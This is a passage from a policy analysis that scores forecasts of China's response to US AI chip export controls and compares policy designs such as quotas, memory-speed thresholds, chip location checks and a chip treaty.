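They also named ten likely transit points, including Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. BIS's November 2026 list of five high-risk countries included those four and Brazil, which was not among the ten. Malaysia was a good choice, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. However, a list of ten candidates in a region full of data centres is likely to contain some correct ones.

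Three weeks later, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) drew on the same research but made a less precise forecast. It expected smuggling to become larger and better organised, and estimated that a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. Epoch AI writes that this prediction "appears to have been borne out". The direction was right, but Epoch AI's own estimates are well over 100,000 chips a year. The CNAS paper also reported simulations ranging from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year, so its forecast could count as correct if scored on the simulations, but was too low if scored on the narrower range.

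### Did anyone predict open release?

None of Flynn, Allen, CNAS, or Gupta and colleagues predicted that having too few chips to serve users would lead Chinese labs to publish their models. Gupta and colleagues noted that Tencent had published Hunyuan-Large's weights, but they did not connect this with a shortage of chips. Amit Kumar made this argument in The Hindu at the end of July 2026, but he was explaining something that had already happened, because Moonshot had by then run out of capacity and published K3.

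Flynn came closest to predicting the motives, though in a discussion of why American companies release free AI software. The reasons included selling related products and earning goodwill. These two motives, neither of which depends on a shortage of compute, also appear to explain much of what Alibaba and DeepSeek have done since.

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected Meta's share of the world's compute to fall because its mostly open models would bring in too little revenue to pay for more chips. Dean therefore saw publishing weights as a cause of a compute shortage, whereas Kumar saw it as a result.

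### China's compute in AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that included Dean's forecast. Dean predicted that the world's AI compute would reach 100 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. He expected China's share to stay at roughly 12% because of continued smuggling, weak enforcement and growing domestic production.

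This looks about right so far. Epoch AI describes its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly 3% of the world's compute, which implies a world total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e for China would then be 13% of the total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* reports a similar share, 11.5%, from Epoch AI's data, but measures it in electrical power. Chinese chips need more power than Nvidia's for the same work, so China's share of power is probably higher than its share of compute.

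Dean also counted rented compute, which Allen had not. He assumed that China was using about half of the compute outside the United States and China, because so much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore. That share was about 4.5% of the world total at the end of 2024. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million rented H100e is 4.7% of a world total of 22 million. The match is partly luck, since both figures are rough and they are a year apart, but Dean had the right order of magnitude for a response that leaves almost no public record.

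The forecast was easier to get right than it may seem, because Dean mostly assumed that China's share would not change, and the project's publications put that share at anywhere from 11% to 15%, depending on the passage and the year. Dean expected Chinese chips to be around three years behind Nvidia's, which was somewhat too optimistic. Huawei's main chip of 2026 does about half as much arithmetic as one Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

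AI 2027 predicted that a lack of compute would lead China's government to combine most of the country's chips in a single national project, starting in 2026. In early December 2026, Chinese compute was still divided among companies competing for customers, and the H200s that the government allowed into the country went to individual companies. The AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 in February 2026, which was too early to test this one.

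Other people were sceptical from the start. On Manifold, where users bet play money on future events, the market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* at one point gave a 9% chance that the Chinese government would nationalise AI research. If that does not happen by 31 December, the forecast will have a Brier score of 0.09² = 0.008. The scenario's own prediction has no Brier score because it describes one possible future without giving the probability of each event. Nationalising research is also not quite the same as pooling chips.

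### How many chips could Huawei make?

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year. TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) contrasted this with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 Ascend chips. In September, Patel and colleagues estimated the year's shipments at 805,000 and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

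But the two numbers measure different things. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) described Lutnick's figure as the number of Ascends that Huawei could make "indigenously", while the 805,000 chips shipped include some with dies from TSMC. The shipments alone do not show that Lutnick was wrong, because Huawei's stock of TSMC dies was large enough to account for the chips above his figure.

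Patel and colleagues' estimate of SMIC's own output does count against Lutnick. They expected SMIC to make dies for about 1 million 910Cs and nearly 500,000 910Bs in 2025, though many of those dies would have to wait for memory. On that estimate, Lutnick's figure was too low by a factor of about seven. If only chips made entirely from Chinese parts count, his figure was too high, because China was making hardly any high-bandwidth memory in 2025 and so could make almost no 910Cs that way.

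Lutnick's figure was also politically useful. A week later, Kessler of BIS repeated it in reply to members of Congress who worried that China was gaining ground, though he also warned against "a false sense of security" (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). By July, Lutnick was stressing how well China could make its own chips to justify selling the H20.

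Patel and colleagues underestimated how many Ascend chips Huawei would make in 2026. They predicted that without more smuggled memory Huawei would make fewer than in 2025, because CXMT could supply memory for only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI now estimates 2026 production at 1.5 million. A third of those chips use foreign memory, which the prediction excluded, but the remaining chips, about 990,000, are still more than three times the forecast.

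Patel and colleagues were nearly right about how much the supply of high-bandwidth memory would limit Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, close to their prediction. Most of the difference between their forecast and Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output comes from 750,000 prompt-processing chips that use slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models or for serving them on a large scale.

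The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) avoided depending on any single production estimate. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it called very aggressive. Even at those volumes, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The 2025 assumption turned out to match Patel and colleagues' best estimate. But CFR's conclusion still held, as Epoch AI also puts Huawei's 2026 output at just under 4% of Nvidia's.

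### Who would supply China in 2026?

After the United States approved sales of the H200, Grunewald forecast where China's new compute would come from in 2026. He expected about 60% to be legally imported H200s, 25% to be Huawei's Ascends, and the rest to be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign plants made illegally. He expected the total to be equivalent to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. He left out rented chips because the users do not own them.

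The forecast works out to Chinese imports of about 480,000 H200s if a B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, the same as a B200. On 14 July Kessler was still telling Congress that exports had been "minimal", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Nvidia then sold perhaps 80,000 H200s, a sixth of the forecast, in the quarter to late October before it stopped shipping them. The forecast for Ascends was 200,000 H100e, while Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production at 880,000.

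His total may still be right, although he was wrong about where most of the compute would come from. Huawei's production and 80,000 H200s add up to 960,000 H100e, or 384,000 B300s, before counting smuggled chips and other Chinese makers' chips. If these add no more than half of that, the total is inside his interval.

The score also depends on whether Hong Kong counts as part of China, because an estimated 600,000 more H200s there have yet to be allowed into the mainland. Grunewald and Aird's 2023 report did count it. By that definition, China has imported about 680,000 H200s, more than Grunewald predicted, and its total compute is slightly above the top of his interval. But Chinese developers cannot use most of those chips.

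He may have reasoned that buyers short of compute would take the best chips they could legally get. But Beijing had already kept out the H20, so anyone forecasting H200 imports had a precedent to consult.

TrendForce's estimates of the domestic share depend heavily on what is counted. In June 2025 the firm projected that Chinese chipmakers would supply 40% of China's AI server market that year and that imports would fall from 63% to about 42%. The remaining 18% was probably chips that the large internet companies design for themselves. In August 2026 TrendForce projected a domestic share of nearly 90% for the year, but this was a share of the high-end AI chip market, and its description of domestic supply included the companies' own designs. If the 18% counts as domestic, the comparable share for 2025 was 58%, and the rise was about 30 percentage points instead of 50.

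TrendForce's August projection seems reasonable. Huawei's 880,000 H100e would be 92% of the total when added to 80,000 imported H200s, not counting smuggled chips or those from other Chinese makers. But by August more than half the year was over and very few H200s had arrived, so the projection required much less foresight than the earlier forecasts.

### The pattern of errors

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Timing | Size |
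|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn, February 2020: China replaces banned chips | Yes, under somewhat different rules | No date | No number |
| CSIS, October 2022: smuggling through shell companies and foreign subsidiaries | Yes | No date | No number |
| CSIS, October 2022: advanced chip plants may slow or stop | No | No date | No number |
| Grunewald and Aird, October 2023: 5,500 chips smuggled in 2025 | Yes | Late, since smuggling was already large in 2024 | 40 to 50 times too low |
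| Gupta and colleagues, November 2024: software makes up for weak chips | Yes, and it had begun | No date | No number |
| Dean, April 2025: China keeps about 12% of world compute | So far | Runs to the end of 2027 | About right |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025: one national AI project | Not so far | Expected from 2026 | Cannot be scored |
| Lutnick, June 2025: 200,000 Huawei chips | Depends on the definition | Right year | Up to seven times too low |
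| Patel and colleagues, September 2025: Ascend output falls in 2026 | Apparently not | Right year | About three times too low |
| Grunewald, 2026: most new compute is H200s | Not on the mainland | Year not over | About six times too high for H200s |

Forecasters were good at naming responses, but this was the easiest part of forecasting. Smuggling, stockpiling of machines and efficient training had all already begun by the time forecasters predicted them. Forecasts without numbers could hardly be wrong, since a single smuggled chip or efficient model would have confirmed one.

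Where forecasters gave numbers, they mostly expected too little from the routes that the United States had tried to close and too much from the one it reopened. There are only a few such forecasts, and they are not independent, because two concern Huawei and Grunewald worked on two others. Forgotten forecasts might also include some that greatly exaggerated China's response. Still, this pattern would make the controls look more effective in advance than they turned out to be.

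Several forecasters erred because they analysed one way for China to obtain compute but missed an alternative. Allen considered chips going to foreign data centres but assumed they would then have to be moved to China. Patel and colleagues estimated how much fast memory China had, but not what Huawei could do with slower memory. Forecasts of aggregate figures were more accurate. Dean was about right on China's share of compute, CFR on Huawei's size relative to Nvidia, and Grunewald perhaps on the total for 2026.

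The invented country from the first section suggests why forecasters did better on totals than on individual sources. When customs officers there stop all smuggling, home production rises by 39% while the total falls by only 22%. A forecaster who failed to foresee the crackdown would be badly wrong about both sources but less wrong about their sum. Forecasts of totals also look better than they should, because the estimates of the real totals are so uncertain that many different forecasts are consistent with them.

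Forecasters also had trouble predicting what governments would do. Allen understood that Washington meant to keep its chip thresholds fixed, so that China would fall further behind as other countries' chips improved. BIS tightened the rules a year later, and the next administration loosened them. AI 2027 forecast that Beijing would take over Chinese AI companies' chips, and Grunewald expected Beijing to allow imports of American chips. These decisions changed China's supply by hundreds of thousands of chips, and no model of smuggling routes or factory output could have predicted them.

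### Forecasts that are still open

Some predictions have yet to be tested. If Dean is right about the world total and China's share of it, China will have about 12 million H100e at the end of 2027, more than four times ChinaTalk's recent estimate. Europe 2031 predicts that China's share will rise to around 15% by 2031. CFR's figures put Huawei at 2% of Nvidia's computing power in 2027. Heim expected the gap between American and Chinese models to widen once training needed millions of chips.

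Even after the forecasts' target dates pass, it may be hard to judge which were right, because estimates of China's compute are imprecise. ChinaTalk's 90% range, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, corresponds to 8% to 22% of the world total. Unless the estimates improve, nobody will be able to tell whether a forecast of 12% or one of 15% was more accurate.

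## Designing restrictions that allow for the response

Forecasters did better on China's total compute than on any single source of it, so a government planning a restriction could start from the total it expects its rival to end up with. To get there, it has to estimate how much of the denied compute each substitute returns and how soon. It also has to ask whether the rival would give the substitute up if the restriction ended. For China, the answers are roughly these:

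| Substitute | Share of China's compute | How soon | If the restriction ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | About a sixth, perhaps more | Weeks to months | Buyers of newly legal chips would stop paying smugglers |
| Chips rented abroad | About a third | Months | Companies could move much of the work home |
| Chinese-made chips | About a third, many with foreign parts | Years | The factories would remain, and Beijing protects them |
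| More efficient methods | Not measured in chips | Months to years | Engineers would keep what they had learned |
| Open release, so that others serve the model | Unknown | Days | A lab could close its next model but not recall earlier ones |

The shares include compute that China would have had without the controls, so they are upper limits on what the responses gave back.

### The net effect of a ban

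Suppose a country would buy 1 million H100e a year from a foreign seller, and the seller's government bans the sales for five years. Smugglers bring back a share L of those chips. Home chipmakers also expand because of the ban. They add nothing in the first year, g in the second, 2g in the third and 4g by the fifth. Over the five years, the country loses

5,000,000 × (1 − L) − 10g

| Share smuggled back | Loss if g = 0 | Loss if g = 100,000 | Loss if g = 250,000 |
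|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 million | 3.5 million | 2.0 million |
| 30% | 3.5 million | 2.5 million | 1.0 million |
| 50% | 2.5 million | 1.5 million | 0 |

Only output that the ban caused belongs in g. Nobody knows how many of its chips Huawei would have made without the ban, and subtracting all of them would make the controls look less effective than they are.

With 30% smuggled back and g at 250,000, the country loses 1 million H100e in total, but the losses come early. Compared with having no ban, it is 700,000 behind in the first year, slightly ahead by the fourth, and 300,000 ahead in the fifth. If the seller's government then lifts the ban, the country can buy foreign chips again while its new factories keep making an extra 1 million H100e a year. One year of that extra production offsets the country's entire loss from the ban, unless the home-made chips replace some of the foreign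 ones.

The ban could still be worthwhile if compute matters most in the early years, for instance because a lead in automated research compounds. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the best chips are also hard to stockpile because new generations soon outclass them.

The formula can also be used to compare two ways to tighten the ban. Cutting smuggling from 50% to 10% denies the country another 400,000 H100e every year from the start, or 2 million over five years. Restricting chipmaking machines, so that g falls from 250,000 to 100,000, denies nothing in the first year but 600,000 in the fifth, and 1.5 million in all. These figures assume that smuggling and domestic chipmaking are independent. In practice, a crackdown on smugglers would send some of their customers to domestic chipmakers, so it would deny the country less than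 2 million.

### Chipmaking machines and memory

ITIF would keep the controls on chipmaking machines but drop the broad bans on chips. It cites Huawei's Ascend 910, which TSMC made in Taiwan in 2019. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it had a slightly better version. However, Huawei later obtained millions of TSMC dies through front companies, which weakens the example.

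In the worked example, dropping the chip ban gives the rival back the whole 5 million H100e. In return, the seller's government faces a rival whose chipmakers have few customers and poor machines, so a ban in a later emergency would do far more damage. ITIF's plan is therefore mostly a way of keeping a threat in reserve. It also depends on Beijing letting Chinese companies buy the chips, which it mostly did not do with the H200.

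Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit domestic chip production sooner than controls on chipmaking machines, because a chipmaker needs new memory for every chip. By the rough estimate given earlier, Huawei's workarounds replaced only about 18% of what the HBM control took away. The control would have worked sooner without the month's notice that allowed stockpiling. An immediate ban is harder on suppliers that already have goods on the way, but a government can exempt those shipments.

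Both kinds of control also create customers for Chinese toolmakers and memory makers. ITIF concedes that the machine controls reduce American and allied toolmakers' sales, and that China may eventually work around some of the controls.

### Thresholds that count memory speed

Nvidia could sell the H20 because BIS limited arithmetic and not memory. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, an essay written before the April 2025 ban, explains why this mattered. A chip that is writing an answer typically uses about 10% of its arithmetic capacity, against 30% to 50% in training, because it spends most of its time fetching data. If it has to read N bytes for each token, then

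tokens per second ≤ memory speed / N

The H20 has less arithmetic hardware than the H100, but this made almost no difference to its peak speed in writing answers. It reads its memory 19% faster than the H100, and Somala reports that its peak writing speed was 20% higher.

A threshold that covers such chips has to apply when either arithmetic or memory speed is too high, unlike the two-part test of October 2022. BIS wrote a better test in January 2026, when it opened the H200 to case-by-case review. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. But the limits are so high that the H200 passes easily. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just passes, which suggests that officials set the limits to fit chips they already meant to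 approve.

Buyers can get around a limit on each chip's memory speed by buying more chips. Two chips at half speed can serve about as many users as one at full speed, as long as the model fits in their memory. To prevent this, a government would have to limit the total memory speed each buyer acquires, much as the November rule on rented chips limits total arithmetic. A strict limit per chip would also cover gaming graphics cards.

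New software can also change which measure matters. Somala notes that DeepSeek's latent attention shrinks the stored keys and values so much that processing short and medium-length conversations again depends more on arithmetic. A threshold on memory alone would therefore become outdated, just as the one on arithmetic did.

Somala's broader claim, that a 30-fold lead in efficiency could more than make up for having 15 times less hardware, is much less convincing. It relies on R1 costing about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, but that figure compares prices. At the time, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60, which included its profit margin. DeepSeek also published R1, so American companies could run it just as efficiently.

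### Fixed lags and quotas

A government could instead let its rival buy any chip that is at least, say, four years old. Somala estimates that the arithmetic speed of AI chips grows about threefold every two years and their memory speed 1.6-fold. A four-year-old chip would then have about a ninth of a new chip's arithmetic speed but almost 40% of its memory speed. The rival would need about nine old chips to match a new one in training, but fewer than three to match it in serving users. Unless the government also limits how many chips the rival can buy, this rule would mainly handicap the rival's training, and the rival could reduce that handicap by spending more on chips and electricity.

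Lutnick measured his lag from what China could make. Under that rule, Nvidia would be allowed to sell a better chip each time Huawei made one. Huawei would always face strong competition, but China would get better foreign chips as a result of its own progress. Anyone who wanted to sell more would also have a reason to exaggerate what Huawei could do.

Belfield suggests selling chips with tightly limited connections to other chips. These could run models for users but could not form the large clusters that frontier training needs. Nvidia's H800 had a milder limit of this kind, and DeepSeek still trained V3 on it, so the limit would have to be much lower.

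A quota directly limits how many chips are sold. In the worked example, a ban with 30% smuggling and g at 250,000 still leaves the country with 4 million H100e over five years. Suppose the seller instead offers a quota of 500,000 a year. If this ends the smuggling and takes enough customers from home chipmakers to reduce g to 100,000, the country gets 3.5 million. That is less than under the ban, although the country gets more in the first year (500,000 instead of 300,000). But if the rival's government protects its chipmakers and g stays at 250,000, the country gets 5 million, as much as with no restriction. The quota also has to cover the chips that smugglers' customers want. In 2025 many of them wanted Blackwells, which a quota of H200s would not replace.

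The January 2026 policy included a 50% cap on sales. A percentage cap rises with sales, so it doesn't fix how much compute the rival gets. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted by Fudan University, objected that BIS can hardly verify where the chips go or how buyers use them, and that China's stock of compute could still grow substantially.

Congress has considered tighter conditions in the AI OVERWATCH Act. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that the bill would ban sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months and forbid blanket approvals for the rest. Before licensing a less advanced chip, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce American supply, break the rules on who may use the chips and for what, or help unauthorised people use them remotely.

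### Checking where a chip is

Belfield describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip answers with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within t milliseconds is at most

100 × t kilometres

away. A chip in Johor can answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26. Its owner can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster. Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but over that distance it would be tens of milliseconds, which makes the test easier.

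A smuggler who extracts the chip's secret key can answer the location test from a device in Johor. Disconnecting the chip from the internet is easier. The government then knows something is wrong, but the chip still works. The test also cannot distinguish between places that are close together. Hong Kong is about 30 kilometres from Shenzhen, which adds 0.3 milliseconds, less than the ordinary variation in network delays, so the test could not enforce the condition that most of ByteDance's and Tencent's H200s stay in Hong Kong. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Johor passes the test every time.

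The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 may not require such checks, though the bill is often described that way. American Compass, a conservative policy group, says it would require location-verification technology. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, quotes the committee's text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* as requiring a "chip security mechanism", which could be a periodic audit at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year to impose it. Rehman points out that a smuggler can prepare for audits unless they are random or come at short notice. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants did this with dummy servers.

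Reports also conflict on how far the Chip Security Act has got, though it was not law as of 3 December. American Compass says the committee passed it 42–0 on 26 March. In July, an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) said that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, would include it along with two other chip bills. Some headlines treated this as settled, but it concerned only the Senate's draft. Semafor then reported that the White House opposed the three bills, and in November Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still called their inclusion possible. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, supported them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day, Marketplace's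 *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) described the bills as under consideration and quoted an advocate who put the chance of at least a couple passing at up to 65%.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that "of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. It sells customers a tool to monitor their chips across data centres, and the tool could show which country a chip is in.

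Foster also plans a bill that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. This would deal with disconnected chips better than a location check. But Beijing already cited the tracking proposal when it questioned Nvidia about the H20. A licence requirement would give it a much better reason to call American chips unsafe, and buyers in other countries might agree.

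### What cloud companies can report

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control compute and counts these records among the few that governments could use today. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report large clusters and identify foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

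Ansari expects identity checks to be simple for one company but difficult across many, because a customer that one provider rejects can split its work among others. Providers could add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at a set fraction of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Splitting such a run among providers is much harder than splitting inference, so the warnings would catch large training runs more reliably.

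Software can also use power use and network traffic to predict whether a job is training a model. In one test it was right 95% of the time, but nobody has tested it systematically on customers who try to fool it. Even without deception, 95% is not accurate enough for automatic enforcement. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs, the software would flag 95 of them along with 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Investigators could still use the alarms to decide which jobs to examine, though ordinary customers would lose some privacy.

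### Allies

A control on chipmaking machines fails if another country sells them instead, and European exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled after the American controls. According to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, the MATCH Act, one of the three bills in the Senate's draft, would tighten controls on machines that China gets from foreign suppliers. This pressure can work on countries that depend on American parts, but it also gives their companies a reason to design their machines without them. Agreeing on a common starting date for controls would do more to prevent the kind of stockpiling that preceded the Dutch and Japanese controls.

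Chatham House argues that allies need a stable position to follow, and that Washington's reversals on chip sales have made their planning harder. Allies may also object to terms like those in a draft BIS rule of early 2026, which the administration withdrew in March. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, the rule would have required licences worldwide, with a lighter procedure for purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. For purchases of more than 200,000, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. Fudan adds that American inspections would have turned foreign data centres into something like US enclaves, a complaint that European governments building their own AI capacity might share. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, suspected that the administration wanted bargaining power over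 allies rather than security.

### Open models at home

American developers could respond to the spread of Chinese open models by publishing good ones themselves, perhaps with public money. But Chinese labs could also download, study and distil these models. Somala would weigh the lead the United States gives up with each release against how well each country can use the model.

Releasing an American open model no better than Kimi K3 would give Chinese labs little, but few of K3's users would switch to it. A much better model would attract those users, but it would also give Chinese labs a stronger model than they could have trained. The best models to support are therefore slightly better than the best Chinese open model, and American developers would have to keep replacing them as Chinese models improve.

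### Trading chips for assurances

All of these designs leave the rival with no approved way to get the best chips, so it looks for other ways. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, an International AI Agency would set safeguards for large training runs, and countries that complied could buy advanced chips in large quantities. Belfield models the agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards.

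Belfield would build it in four steps:

- Each advanced chip gets an identity number, and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to begin.
- The last recorded holder becomes responsible if a chip goes missing, and auditors check the registry at random.
- Manufacturers build in security features such as location checks.
- Members stop selling large quantities to countries that have not accepted the safeguards.

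He acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, methods that need less compute and domestically made chips, but no more than the existing controls do. In September 2024 he could still describe smuggling as small, but that is hard to maintain given Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 H100 equivalents for 2025. He also thinks non-members would resent the agreement, as many countries resent the nuclear treaty, and he expects China to stay out of the agency at first.

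According to Ansari, the tools a treaty most needs, such as counters on each chip that record how much it has computed, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to build them and another four years to install them widely. By then, China may make enough of its own chips to care less about access. Beijing's refusal of most H200s, which came with far lighter conditions, is a discouraging sign for a treaty. But a treaty could offer a dependable supply and limits that also bind American labs, which those sales did not.

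### The case for narrower controls, or none

In the worked example, someone who expects half of the banned chips to leak and China's own output to grow by an extra 250,000 H100e a year should oppose the ban even if it costs the seller nothing. With less leakage, the case against the ban depends on its cost. Before the 2025 ban, Nvidia was selling roughly 300,000 H20s a quarter, worth about $4.6 billion. Measured by arithmetic speed, it gave up about $100,000 in sales for every H100e the ban denied China, which is a very high price for limiting training. Measured by memory speed, it gave up only about $13,000 per H100 equivalent, so the ban makes much more sense as a limit on inference. Both figures are too high if Nvidia could use the same manufacturing capacity to make chips it could sell elsewhere, and too low if smugglers replaced some of the H20s.

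ITIF adds that Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the rules and took a $5.5 billion charge when the rules changed. A company that expects such changes will put less effort into complying with the next rule.

Chatham House objects to relying on any single restriction, because someone will eventually find a way around it. Besides controls on chips, training runs and cloud access, it would limit what users may ask of powerful models and how often. Evading all of these is harder than evading one. But the limits on questions and the cloud checks only work on models that a company keeps on its own servers, so they cannot stop anyone from running a published model such as K3. American limits on training also do not bind a lab in Beijing. Chips are one of the few restricted items that a Chinese lab still needs from abroad, which is a reason to keep some control on them even under Chatham House's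 plan.

The case for having no controls depends on both heavy leakage and fast growth in the rival's domestic chip output. Leakage may already be heavy, but Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and part of it is not a response to the controls. The case for narrower controls requires only that the harm from some restrictions outweighs the benefit of denying the rival compute. This was probably true of the 2025 ban on the H20, judged as a limit on training.

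### What a government would have to measure

The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the Commerce Department certify what a sale will not do. It would not make anyone estimate what a ban achieves. For that, a government would need regular figures for each part of the calculation:

- What Chinese companies would have bought. Cancelled orders and rejected licence applications give a rough idea, although companies may ask for more than they need.
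- How many restricted chips have disappeared, from random audits.
- How much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, from cloud companies' reports.
- How many chips China makes, with those that contain foreign dies or memory counted separately, and a stated estimate of how many it would have made anyway.

Random audits would improve today's smuggling estimates the most, because they would replace the guess about what share of smuggling investigators detect. With a registry like Belfield's, auditors could choose 3,000 chips at random from all those sold in South-east Asia and ask to see each one. They would have to test each chip's key, because a smuggler can copy a label. If 5% of the chips were missing, the true share would very probably be between 4% and 6%, though the missing chips would not necessarily be in China.

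Prices are an earlier warning sign than counts. Somala estimates that controls take one to two years to have their full effect, and longer for inference chips, so a review after six months would find little change in China's models. But a rise in the hourly price Chinese companies pay to use a restricted chip, relative to prices elsewhere, would appear within weeks.

Before a rule takes effect, the government should also publish its forecast with ranges and name the results that would make it change course. It might commit to reconsider a ban if audits find that more than 30% of the denied compute reached China anyway, or if China's extra domestic production exceeds the compute still denied. Otherwise officials could claim afterwards that any outcome fit their forecast, as people could with the many earlier warnings that contained no numbers. The end of the 18-month limit in the AI OVERWATCH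 Act would be a natural time for this review.

The estimates should come from someone other than the officials who defend the policy. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department's account of how well China could make chips changed with the policy it was defending.
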